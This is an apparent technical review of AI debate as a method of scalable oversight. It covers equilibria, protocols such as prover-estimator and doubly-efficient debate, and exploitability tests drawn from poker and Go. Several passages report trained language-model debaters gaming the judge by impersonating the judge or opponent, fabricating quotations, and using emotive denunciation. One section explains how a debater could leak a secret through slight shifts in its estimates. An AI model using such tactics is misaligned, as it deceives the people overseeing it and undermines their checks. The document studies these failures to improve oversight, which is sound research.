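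Some later studies avoid full training. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write several responses and kept the best. This method is a crude best-response oracle that searches only a handful of samples. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests untrained critics on code and logic problems. Debate improved a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five debater-judge pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique.

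In 2026, two groups used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics problems. Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues got different results. They suggest this is because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement.

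In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob. For each problem, the training system picked a turn at random, generated the debate once up to that point, then sampled several alternatives for that turn and completed the debate from each. Comparing the rewards showed which alternative worked best against the current opponent. External-sampling Monte Carlo CFR makes a similar comparison, but it tries every move and keeps a regret total for each.

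Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the debate, Alice did not learn to manipulate the judge in these ways. The improvement in peak accuracy closed about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers.

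Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only when Alice lost, and by late in training he rarely conceded. With the normal judge, he pointed out skipped steps and quibbled about wording. With a weaker judge, he made up quotations and errors. Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more accurate, although she also resorted to bold text and accusations.

Another test bears on the oracle assumption, which is that a strong response is available in one step. The researchers held Alice's model fixed and used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob improved only slowly, even though the same model learned to recognise wrong solutions in a separate run. Either the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or the judge was too hard to persuade. In both cases, training did not quickly find a strong response.

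### Which guarantees carry over to trained debaters

A debate too large to enumerate still has a value if the judge is frozen, the length is limited and the debaters' rewards are opposed. If both debaters also see all the evidence and take turns, they can play optimally without randomising. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, these results hold only approximately because of the penalties for bad formatting and long critiques.

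The √(T log N) bound does not carry over to language-model training. It requires finding the best strategy in the entire game at every round, adding noise to the payoffs, and averaging over all the rounds, whereas language-model training makes small adjustments to one network and normally keeps a single version of it. The guarantee for policy gradients is closer to actual practice, but Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, so outsiders can't check whether it meets the guarantee's conditions. They also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

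Lechner and colleagues identify another gap in the oracle results, which treat the payoff table as fixed and assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. In their model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides, and wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct cases where d mistakes are enough to learn from a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d · k. If d is 20 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 debates, the learner could give around 2,000 wrong answers, or 20%, ignoring constant factors. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, its error rate can eventually fall to about that of the labels, which here is 1%.

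## Changing the rules so that an easier solver applies

The methods so far take the debate's rules as given, but a developer can change the rules to make the game easier to solve. Some changes turn hidden evidence into open evidence, so backward induction works again. Others give the debaters a simple honest strategy, so they don't have to search for an equilibrium. If a debater can question separate copies of its opponent, the judge can settle harder questions, but the game becomes harder to solve.

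### Giving both debaters the evidence

In the claim-and-challenge debate, giving Bob the passage too lowers the value of the game from 1/3 to 0 and ends Alice's false claims. A solver can then use minimax instead of a linear program.

Letting Bob read the passage also helps the judge. When Bob can't see it, Alice makes a false claim in one debate in six and Bob leaves a third of those unchallenged, so a false claim succeeds in one debate in 18. He also challenges in four debates out of nine, and each time the judge has to read the passage. When Bob has read the passage, the threat of a challenge deters Alice from making false claims, and the judge never has to read it.

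Verified quotation is a more limited form of disclosure. When there is too much material to show a judge, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, but they stress that this works only if debaters cannot falsify what they reveal. In a game they built for people, two debaters argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right about the colour. Bob can catch a false claim only because he also sees the photograph.

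If Bob can't see the passage, merely allowing Alice to quote it leaves the value at 1/3. When the passage supports her, a bare claim earns her 5/3 on average, because Bob often challenges it and loses double. A quotation that he accepts earns her only 1, so she keeps making bare claims. To change the value, the rules have to require a quotation for every claim. Then, if only supporting passages contain a suitable sentence, Alice can't make false claims and the value falls to 0.

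Quotations taken out of context weaken this rule. Suppose a fraction m of the unsupportive passages contain a sentence that seems to support Alice. If m is 1/3 or more, she can bluff as often as before and the value is still 1/3. If m is smaller, the value falls to m, but Bob accepts every quotation because too few are misleading to justify a challenge. With m = 0.2, the rule reduces Alice's advantage from 1/3 to 0.2, but false claims succeed more often, in one debate in ten compared with one in 18 when quotations were not required.

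Some evidence also can't be shared. A hospital may let one system but not another read a patient's records, and a company may refuse to release a trade secret. Alice may also have learned something in training that is stored only in her weights, so she has no document to hand over. Self-play helps in this last case because both debaters can use the same weights. But a reader commenting on the post by Barnes and colleagues points out that two copies of a model may still know different things during a debate if each uses its computation on its own side. Someone suggests in reply that the copies also share their activations.

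### Letting debaters read each other's activations

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that each debater should see the other's activations from earlier turns. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. They reasoned that chess players see the whole board but not each other's thoughts, which matters when computing power is limited. Sharing activations would make the two debaters something like one agent competing against itself, which should make near-perfect play easier to learn.

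They add that training must treat the shared activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise the training algorithm could adjust Alice's activations directly to make Bob play badly.

If both debaters already see all the evidence, the rule doesn't change the solution, for the same reason that private scratchpads don't change it. Simultaneous rounds still need a payoff table, since the debaters see only past activations. A debater who randomises has to make the random choice after the other debater has looked.

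If Alice has private evidence, the rule could work like disclosing it, because her activations reflect what she has read. But Bob would have to learn to interpret them. Treating the activations as fixed inputs blocks only the most direct way of misleading him. Training still rewards Alice for winning, so it could favour activations that Bob finds hard to read.

Irving and colleagues expect shared activations to make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". The judge does not see Alice's activations, so Bob still has to find an argument that the judge can follow. In the debate about the large number, the activations would help Bob only if Alice knew the factors.

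### Questioning copies that cannot communicate

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues found a different problem in their debates between people at OpenAI. Dishonest debaters used ambiguous terms and later chose whichever meaning suited them. In one debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. The water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't.

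Their solution was cross-examination. Bob can question a copy of Alice from when she made a claim, before she knew how he would attack it. The rules let him ask about ten times and show the judge the answer he prefers. If the copies agree on a meaning, Bob attacks the step that is false under it. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues found this promising in several practical examples, though they thought an evasive debater might still find a way around it.

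In theory, the rule extends what the judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. If debaters in an ordinary debate disagree about the result of a computation with exponentially many steps, they can keep halving the disputed part, as in the prime-counting example, until a single step remains, but only if Alice can write down the contents of the computer's memory at each halfway point. If the contents are longer than the whole transcript, she can only describe them vaguely. Her description may have one reading that fits the first half and another that fits the second, so Bob cannot tell which half to dispute.

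With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for one bit of the memory at one step. The copy doesn't know which half of the computation is in dispute, so it cannot adapt its answer. Its usual answers to all such questions form an enormous table that nobody has to write down. If Alice's final result is false, the table must break the computation's rules at some step. Bob steers the debate to that step, and the judge checks the few bits involved. If Alice gives a bit that differs from the table, Bob questions copies about it until one contradicts her. The table serves as the exponentially long proof that a problem in NEXP may need.

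Cross-examination can also save the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater performs a computation and the other checks a single step. For any yes-or-no question that a circuit can compute, the number of transcript bits the judge must read grows at most logarithmically with the circuit's size. For a circuit of a million gates, that is about 20 bits, ignoring constant factors.

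Separate copies amount to one player with imperfect recall, so the guarantees for the linear program and counterfactual regret minimisation no longer hold. The NEXP result is also consistent with the earlier theorem about debates in which the player arguing for yes forgets.

An equilibrium may not exist. Barnes and colleagues give the example of two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where teammates cannot coordinate secretly and lose if they choose different moves. If teammates each choose at random, they will disagree two times in three. A team's best reply is therefore always a fixed move, but every fixed move loses to another. Giving teammates a shared secret random number would restore an equilibrium by letting them randomise together. In a debate, however, Bob would then no longer know how Alice's copies would answer, and the argument for NEXP depends on his knowing this.

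### Writing out the whole argument

Another approach is to give each debater an honest strategy that works against any opponent, or at least against any fixed one. A developer can then know how an honest debater should play without solving the whole game.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) changes the rules of debate so that an easier solver applies to any question that a program can answer in T steps, including a program that consults human judgement. The honest strategy takes time of order T log T, only slightly more than solving the problem directly, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest debater also wins significantly more often than a dishonest one, even one with unlimited computing power.

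Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version for noisy judgements:

1. Alice estimates the probability that the program's next bit is 1.
2. Independent copies of the debaters each supply a random number, and the sum decides the bit. Neither debater can fix the outcome alone, and a copy that doesn't know the estimate cannot choose a number to suit it.
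3. Bob either lets the debate continue or disputes the estimate.
4. If he disputes it, the judge samples that one step many times and rules on whether the estimate was close enough.

The number of samples is 192d² log 100, where d is 150 × K, rounded up, and K measures how strongly the final answer reacts to errors in the individual steps. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million samples. Theorists call this number constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the program, but no panel of human judges could provide that many samples.

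The debaters also have to write out the full argument. If each claim has 99 subclaims and there are three levels, they have to produce 970,299 judgements at the lowest level, of which the judge examines only the disputed one.

The guarantee assumes that both debaters can obtain the same judgements about the same input. If one step depends on a document that only Alice can read, Bob cannot tell whether her estimate is wrong. He can dispute a step at random, but if only one of T hidden steps is false, he finds it with probability 1/T.

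### Estimating which subclaims are false

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the debaters don't have to write everything out. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she is right, she earns a reward. The possible reward grows at each level, and a human judges the last one.

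This protects Bob against obfuscated arguments. If one of q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his error is only 1/q and she gains little.

An honest Alice can beat any Bob, provided she can answer the subclaims and the argument is stable enough. Stability means that if the probability of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The original definition used conditional probabilities, which made the paper's main theorem incorrect. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses each subclaim's overall probability.

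Protection against a dishonest Alice comes from a leader-follower equilibrium, because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's, which must be fixed first. In the claim-and-challenge debate, Alice could announce her mixed strategy first and still average 1/3. But debaters that are programs of limited size may be unable to carry out the mixed strategies they need, so the order of commitment can matter.

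The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. Each step of the construction compares his probabilities with the truth, which takes exponential computation. The bound on his size contains the factor q · 2^(3q), which exceeds 10 billion for ten subclaims, so the theorem treats q as a small constant. The result holds on average over a distribution of questions, so it allows errors on individual questions.

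This protocol fails when evidence is private, because Bob must be able to query Alice's strategy on the same input that she has. Suppose the debate depends on a hidden passage and Bob's best estimate is always ½. Alice knows whether the passage supports her, so she can always say correctly whether ½ is too high or too low, and she earns half a point at the last level for knowing more than Bob. Her reward for the opening answer depends on whether it matches a random draw based on Bob's estimate. Here that draw is a coin toss, so a false answer earns as much as a true one and she has no incentive to answer honestly.

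### Sampling subclaims

Li and colleagues simplify Bob's task further. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of the argument. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one the judge can check directly.

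In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones she got wrong. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding an error. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of papers Alice says support the claim.

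| Papers that Alice says support her | Errors needed if the claim is false | Bob's chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 90 | 41 | 46% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

If Alice says 50, a single error could change the result, and Bob would have to check every paper to be sure of finding it. In that case the rules let him win by showing that her argument is too fragile.

The measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, which a small linear program computes. The program gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. For 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If there are enough errors to reverse the conclusion, Bob finds one with probability at least 1/ρ by picking a subclaim with probability proportional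 to its weight. The program covers one step of one argument, so it avoids the huge game tree of the sequence form.

With d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least 1/64 per debate. Repeating the debate 191 times raises the chance of catching the claim at least once to at least 95%. This takes up to 191 human judgements, instead of the 970,299 needed to check everything. In general, the number of repetitions needed for high confidence is proportional to ρ^d log n, where n is the length of the question.

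No protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and has no other information about how people make them. Li and colleagues prove that any checker with an error rate of at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements when every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all different. In the same example, with a 5% error rate, the minimum is 58 judgements. The bound applies even if an honest Bob helps and the checker can see how the whole argument divides into subclaims.

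Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy because each debater's honest strategy works on every question, not just on average, whatever the other debater does. This is slightly looser than the textbook meaning, because if Bob happens to know which paper is wrong, he does better in a single debate by picking it than by sampling.

The protocol also requires that

- the debaters agree in advance on how the subclaims determine the claim;
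- an honest Alice can answer the subclaims and divide the problem without making the conclusion too sensitive;
- a person can confirm that the division is valid;
- the judge answers the final question correctly.

These conditions exclude many mathematical arguments. If a proof has 99 steps and all must be correct, ρ is 99.

Of the three protocols, this one depends least on Bob seeing the evidence. He can pick one at random from 99 papers he has never read, as long as the judge can read it. But he needs to know that the list is complete, because sampling from it will not reveal any unfavourable papers that Alice left out.

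Under the protocol, Bob would challenge every claim in the claim-and-challenge debate, because there is only one passage to pick. The original game penalized him for failed challenges, which made it worthwhile for Alice to lie occasionally. Without that penalty, she has no reason to lie, but the judge has to read the passage every time she claims support.

### Correct verdicts that still reveal too much

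All three guarantees concern the verdict. Holland and colleagues object that a debater can win honestly and still use the transcript for another purpose. Usually many true arguments would win, and a debater can choose among them to influence what the judge learns or believes about something else.

The version of doubly-efficient debate described above demonstrates this. The judge tolerates small errors in Alice's estimates, so she can shift each one slightly in a direction that depends on a secret. Each shift reveals little about the secret, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Bob gains nothing by disputing the shifts because they don't affect who wins.

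In the paper's partial remedy, Bob looks for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This limits how far Alice can keep shifting her estimates, but the judge must do more work, and the paper does not claim that the remedy keeps the transcript confidential.

The objection doesn't refute the theorems about verdicts, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hidden information in subclaims as a problem for future protocols. The objection matters most where a developer has withheld confidential evidence from Bob, since Alice could leak that evidence while winning honestly. Disclosing the evidence to Bob would not prevent the leak, because Alice would still choose among several winning arguments. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob picks subclaims with fixed probabilities, which limits his freedom to send signals, but Alice still decides how to divide the claim.

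## Checking whether trained debaters are near optimal play

The guarantees for these protocols depend on the debaters playing well, which a long training run does not ensure. Developers can check this directly by freezing one debater, finding the best possible opponent for it, and measuring how much that opponent gains. A solver can find that opponent exactly in a small debate, but in a large one developers have to train an opponent, and its success gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the debater is.

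### The best-response test

Suppose training for the claim-and-challenge debate produces a Bob who challenges every claim. Alice's best response is to claim support only when she has it. She averages 1/2 instead of the game's value of 1/3, so Bob's exploitability is 1/6. A Bob who accepts every claim lets her average 1, so his exploitability is 2/3.

Testing both debaters removes the need to know the value of the game. Suppose Alice makes a false claim half the time when she has no support, and Bob challenges half of all claims. The best response to Bob earns Alice 1/2, and the best response to Alice limits her to 1/4. The difference of 1/4 is the sum of their exploitabilities, 1/6 for Bob and 1/12 for Alice. This sum is again the duality gap, which *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls NashConv.

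A best response is easier to compute than an equilibrium because the opponent's strategy is fixed. Bob's moves become chance moves with known probabilities, so Alice doesn't need to randomise, and a solver can find her best plan in one backward pass through the tree. If Bob is also deterministic, only 1,000 of the million transcripts can occur in the six-turn debate with ten statements per turn and open evidence.

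With hidden evidence, the responder must choose one reply for all the passages it cannot tell apart. The solver weights each possible passage by its original probability and by how likely the frozen debater would be to make the same statements after reading it. Two-thirds of the claims from the Alice above are true, so Bob loses 2/3 on average if he challenges and 1 if he accepts, which means he should challenge.

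A test that lets the responder see the passage overstates exploitability. Against Alice's equilibrium strategy, a Bob who could see the passage would accept true claims and challenge false ones, reducing her expected payoff to −1/6. The test would then give an exploitability of 1/2 instead of 0. Timbers and colleagues avoid this by sampling the hidden information according to how likely each possibility is, given the frozen player's strategy. To do the same with a language model, a tester could give the model each candidate document and compute how likely it was to write the same statement. Private reasoning makes this harder because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same statement.

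### Lower bounds from imperfect attackers

In no-limit poker, computing a full best response is infeasible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, use a shortcut called local best response. Their attacker keeps a probability for each of the opponent's 1,326 possible hands and updates these probabilities after every action. On its turn, it picks the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming that nobody bets afterwards.

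Even this simple attacker won several big blinds per hand from the leading programs, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The top three programs in that year's computer poker competition had differed by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

An attacker must follow the game's rules, so it cannot win more on average than a best response would. Winning more than chance explains therefore proves that the player has a weakness, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was poor. Lisý and Bowling demonstrate this with a poker player who always calls, whose exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand. An attacker that could only fold or call won nothing against this player. With larger bets available, it won 34 big blinds per hand. It won 49 when it had to wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, because without that restriction it bet everything too early.

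Timbers and colleagues instead train an attacker, using a neural network and tree search. *Approximate Exploitability* compares it with exact best responses in two small games, where the neural version achieved 86% to 97% of the exact figure. On simple strategies in a larger poker game, neither kind of attacker was always better:

| Frozen strategy | Share of exploitability that the trained attacker found | Share that local best response found |
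|---|---|---|
| Always call | 69% | 99% |
| Play at random | 99% | 65% |

It therefore makes sense to run several kinds of attack and keep the highest result. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a poker benchmark, includes both of these.

For a debate with an unknown value, a developer can train one attacker against each debater. If an attacking Alice beats the trained Bob with probability a, and an attacking Bob beats the trained Alice with probability b, their combined exploitability is at least

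a + b − 1,

measured in probability of winning. Rates of 65% and 55% would give at least 20 percentage points. One attacker's win rate is not enough, because the rules may favour that role anyway.

How much training the attacker needed is also worth reporting, because exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

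### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go has open information, alternating turns and a clear winner, so optimal play needs no randomising. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze its weights and trained an attacker on games against it. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and practised against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo.

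The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of games. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

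The attacker beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, so no single ranking by strength can describe the attacker, KataGo and the amateurs. Self-play had made KataGo excellent against the opponents it met in training but had barely reduced its weakness to this attacker.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to its self-play training.
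- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds.
- They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
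| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker with the 91% win rate used a new trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position kept KataGo from recapturing. The other attackers in the table used variants of the ring.

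The defences helped somewhat, since more search almost stopped the separately trained attacker and each defended program learned to beat the attacks it had trained against. But at the lower search setting, that attacker reached 81% with less than 5% of the defended program's training compute. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a developer who allocates compute mainly to defence will probably run out of attacks to train on.

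Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case for defence because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn. A debater can write almost anything, and the judge of a debate makes mistakes, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner exactly. The Go results therefore give little reason to expect that strong debaters with open evidence will be hard to exploit.

### Why win rate and judge accuracy are poor substitutes

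If Alice plays her equilibrium strategy in the claim-and-challenge debate, she averages exactly 1/3 whatever strategy Bob uses. We therefore can't use her average score to tell whether Bob is playing optimally or accepting everything.

*DeepStack* (2017) describes poker programs that tied with each other but differed vastly in exploitability. It also notes that earlier work on limit hold'em found no discernible relation between head-to-head results and exploitability. In a small poker game, a program trained by Timbers and colleagues lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium player and was slightly more exploitable than random play.

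Judge accuracy does not measure how close debaters are to equilibrium. If Bob challenges every claim, the passage is always revealed and every verdict is right, but his exploitability is 1/6. In equilibrium his exploitability is zero, yet a false claim succeeds in one debate in 18.

Debate could also produce bad verdicts even when the debaters are close to equilibrium. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, by Wells and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the critic learned to denounce every solution in emotive language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the other debater could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Against a judge this easy to sway, the critic's tactics may be close to optimal.

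Prover-estimator debate is a partial exception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a developer can tell from Alice's expected payoff whether training has succeeded, because it falls below a known threshold if she cannot support her claims. But this works only if Bob plays close to his best reply. Alice could get a high payoff with a bad argument against a weak Bob, so the developer still needs to test how well Bob plays.

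### Warning signs during training

Cycling win rates suggest the debaters are rotating through counter-strategies, as Alice and Bob did with fixed strategies in the bridge debate. One check is whether old versions of the debaters start winning again. *ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge.

A steady win rate does not rule out cycling, because both debaters may be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore also matched each debater against opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in training. Alice made progress until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no clear cycles after that. But a slow cycle can look like progress in comparisons this close together, since in both cases each version beats the one just before it. Matches against much older versions would distinguish the two.

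If a debater wins only against its current opponent, it has probably adapted to that opponent's habits. Training against a pool of past opponents helps, but beating that whole pool is still weak evidence of near-optimal play. After nine rounds of training against attackers, the defended KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds but still lost to new ones.

Deterministic play is a problem only where the debate requires randomising. A developer can check for it by running a debater many times with the same evidence and transcript and counting how often it chooses each kind of move. Varied wording is not enough, because a Bob who challenges every claim still gives away 1/6, however he phrases his challenges. The sampling settings also matter, because always taking the most likely option would turn a Bob who challenges claims at the correct rate of two-thirds into one who challenges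 them all.

The most serious warning sign is that judge accuracy rises while a fresh attacker still wins. The judge may handle the debaters' usual arguments well, but the debaters have not learned to answer less familiar ones. The attacker's transcripts help locate the fault. If the losing debater had a good reply available, it needs better training. If the attacker won by impersonating the judge or writing at great length, the judge or the rules need to change.

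### The missing test for language-model debaters

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a new opponent to win against a frozen language-model debater, though a small or very recent one may exist. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* measured skill by win rate against other checkpoints from training. Kenton and colleagues trained a Bob against a frozen Alice, but they rewarded Bob for correct verdicts rather than for winning, so Bob's score doesn't measure how exploitable Alice is.

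The best-of-N experiment in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* comes closer in one respect. Gould and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then had a judge score every pair. For each solution, the critique in the lowest-scoring pair is the critic's exact best response within the sample. The researchers could also vary the critic's strength without generating more text, by calculating the results of picking the best of m random draws from the pool. With m = 10, the critic finds the strongest of the 50 critiques about 18% of the time.

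A stronger critic added little in this experiment, but a trained attacker might still defeat the solutions. A sample of 50 will rarely include arguments that the model almost never writes, but reinforcement learning can gradually make them common.

The test is affordable, at least for small models. Generating the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost Arcadia Alignment about $500 per question. Wells and colleagues estimate about $250 for a 100-step run that trains both debaters with a 30-billion-parameter model, and an attack would need to train only one debater. Several runs from different starting points would be better than one long run. Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone trick by starting from an early version of their attacker that had not yet learned to use the ring.
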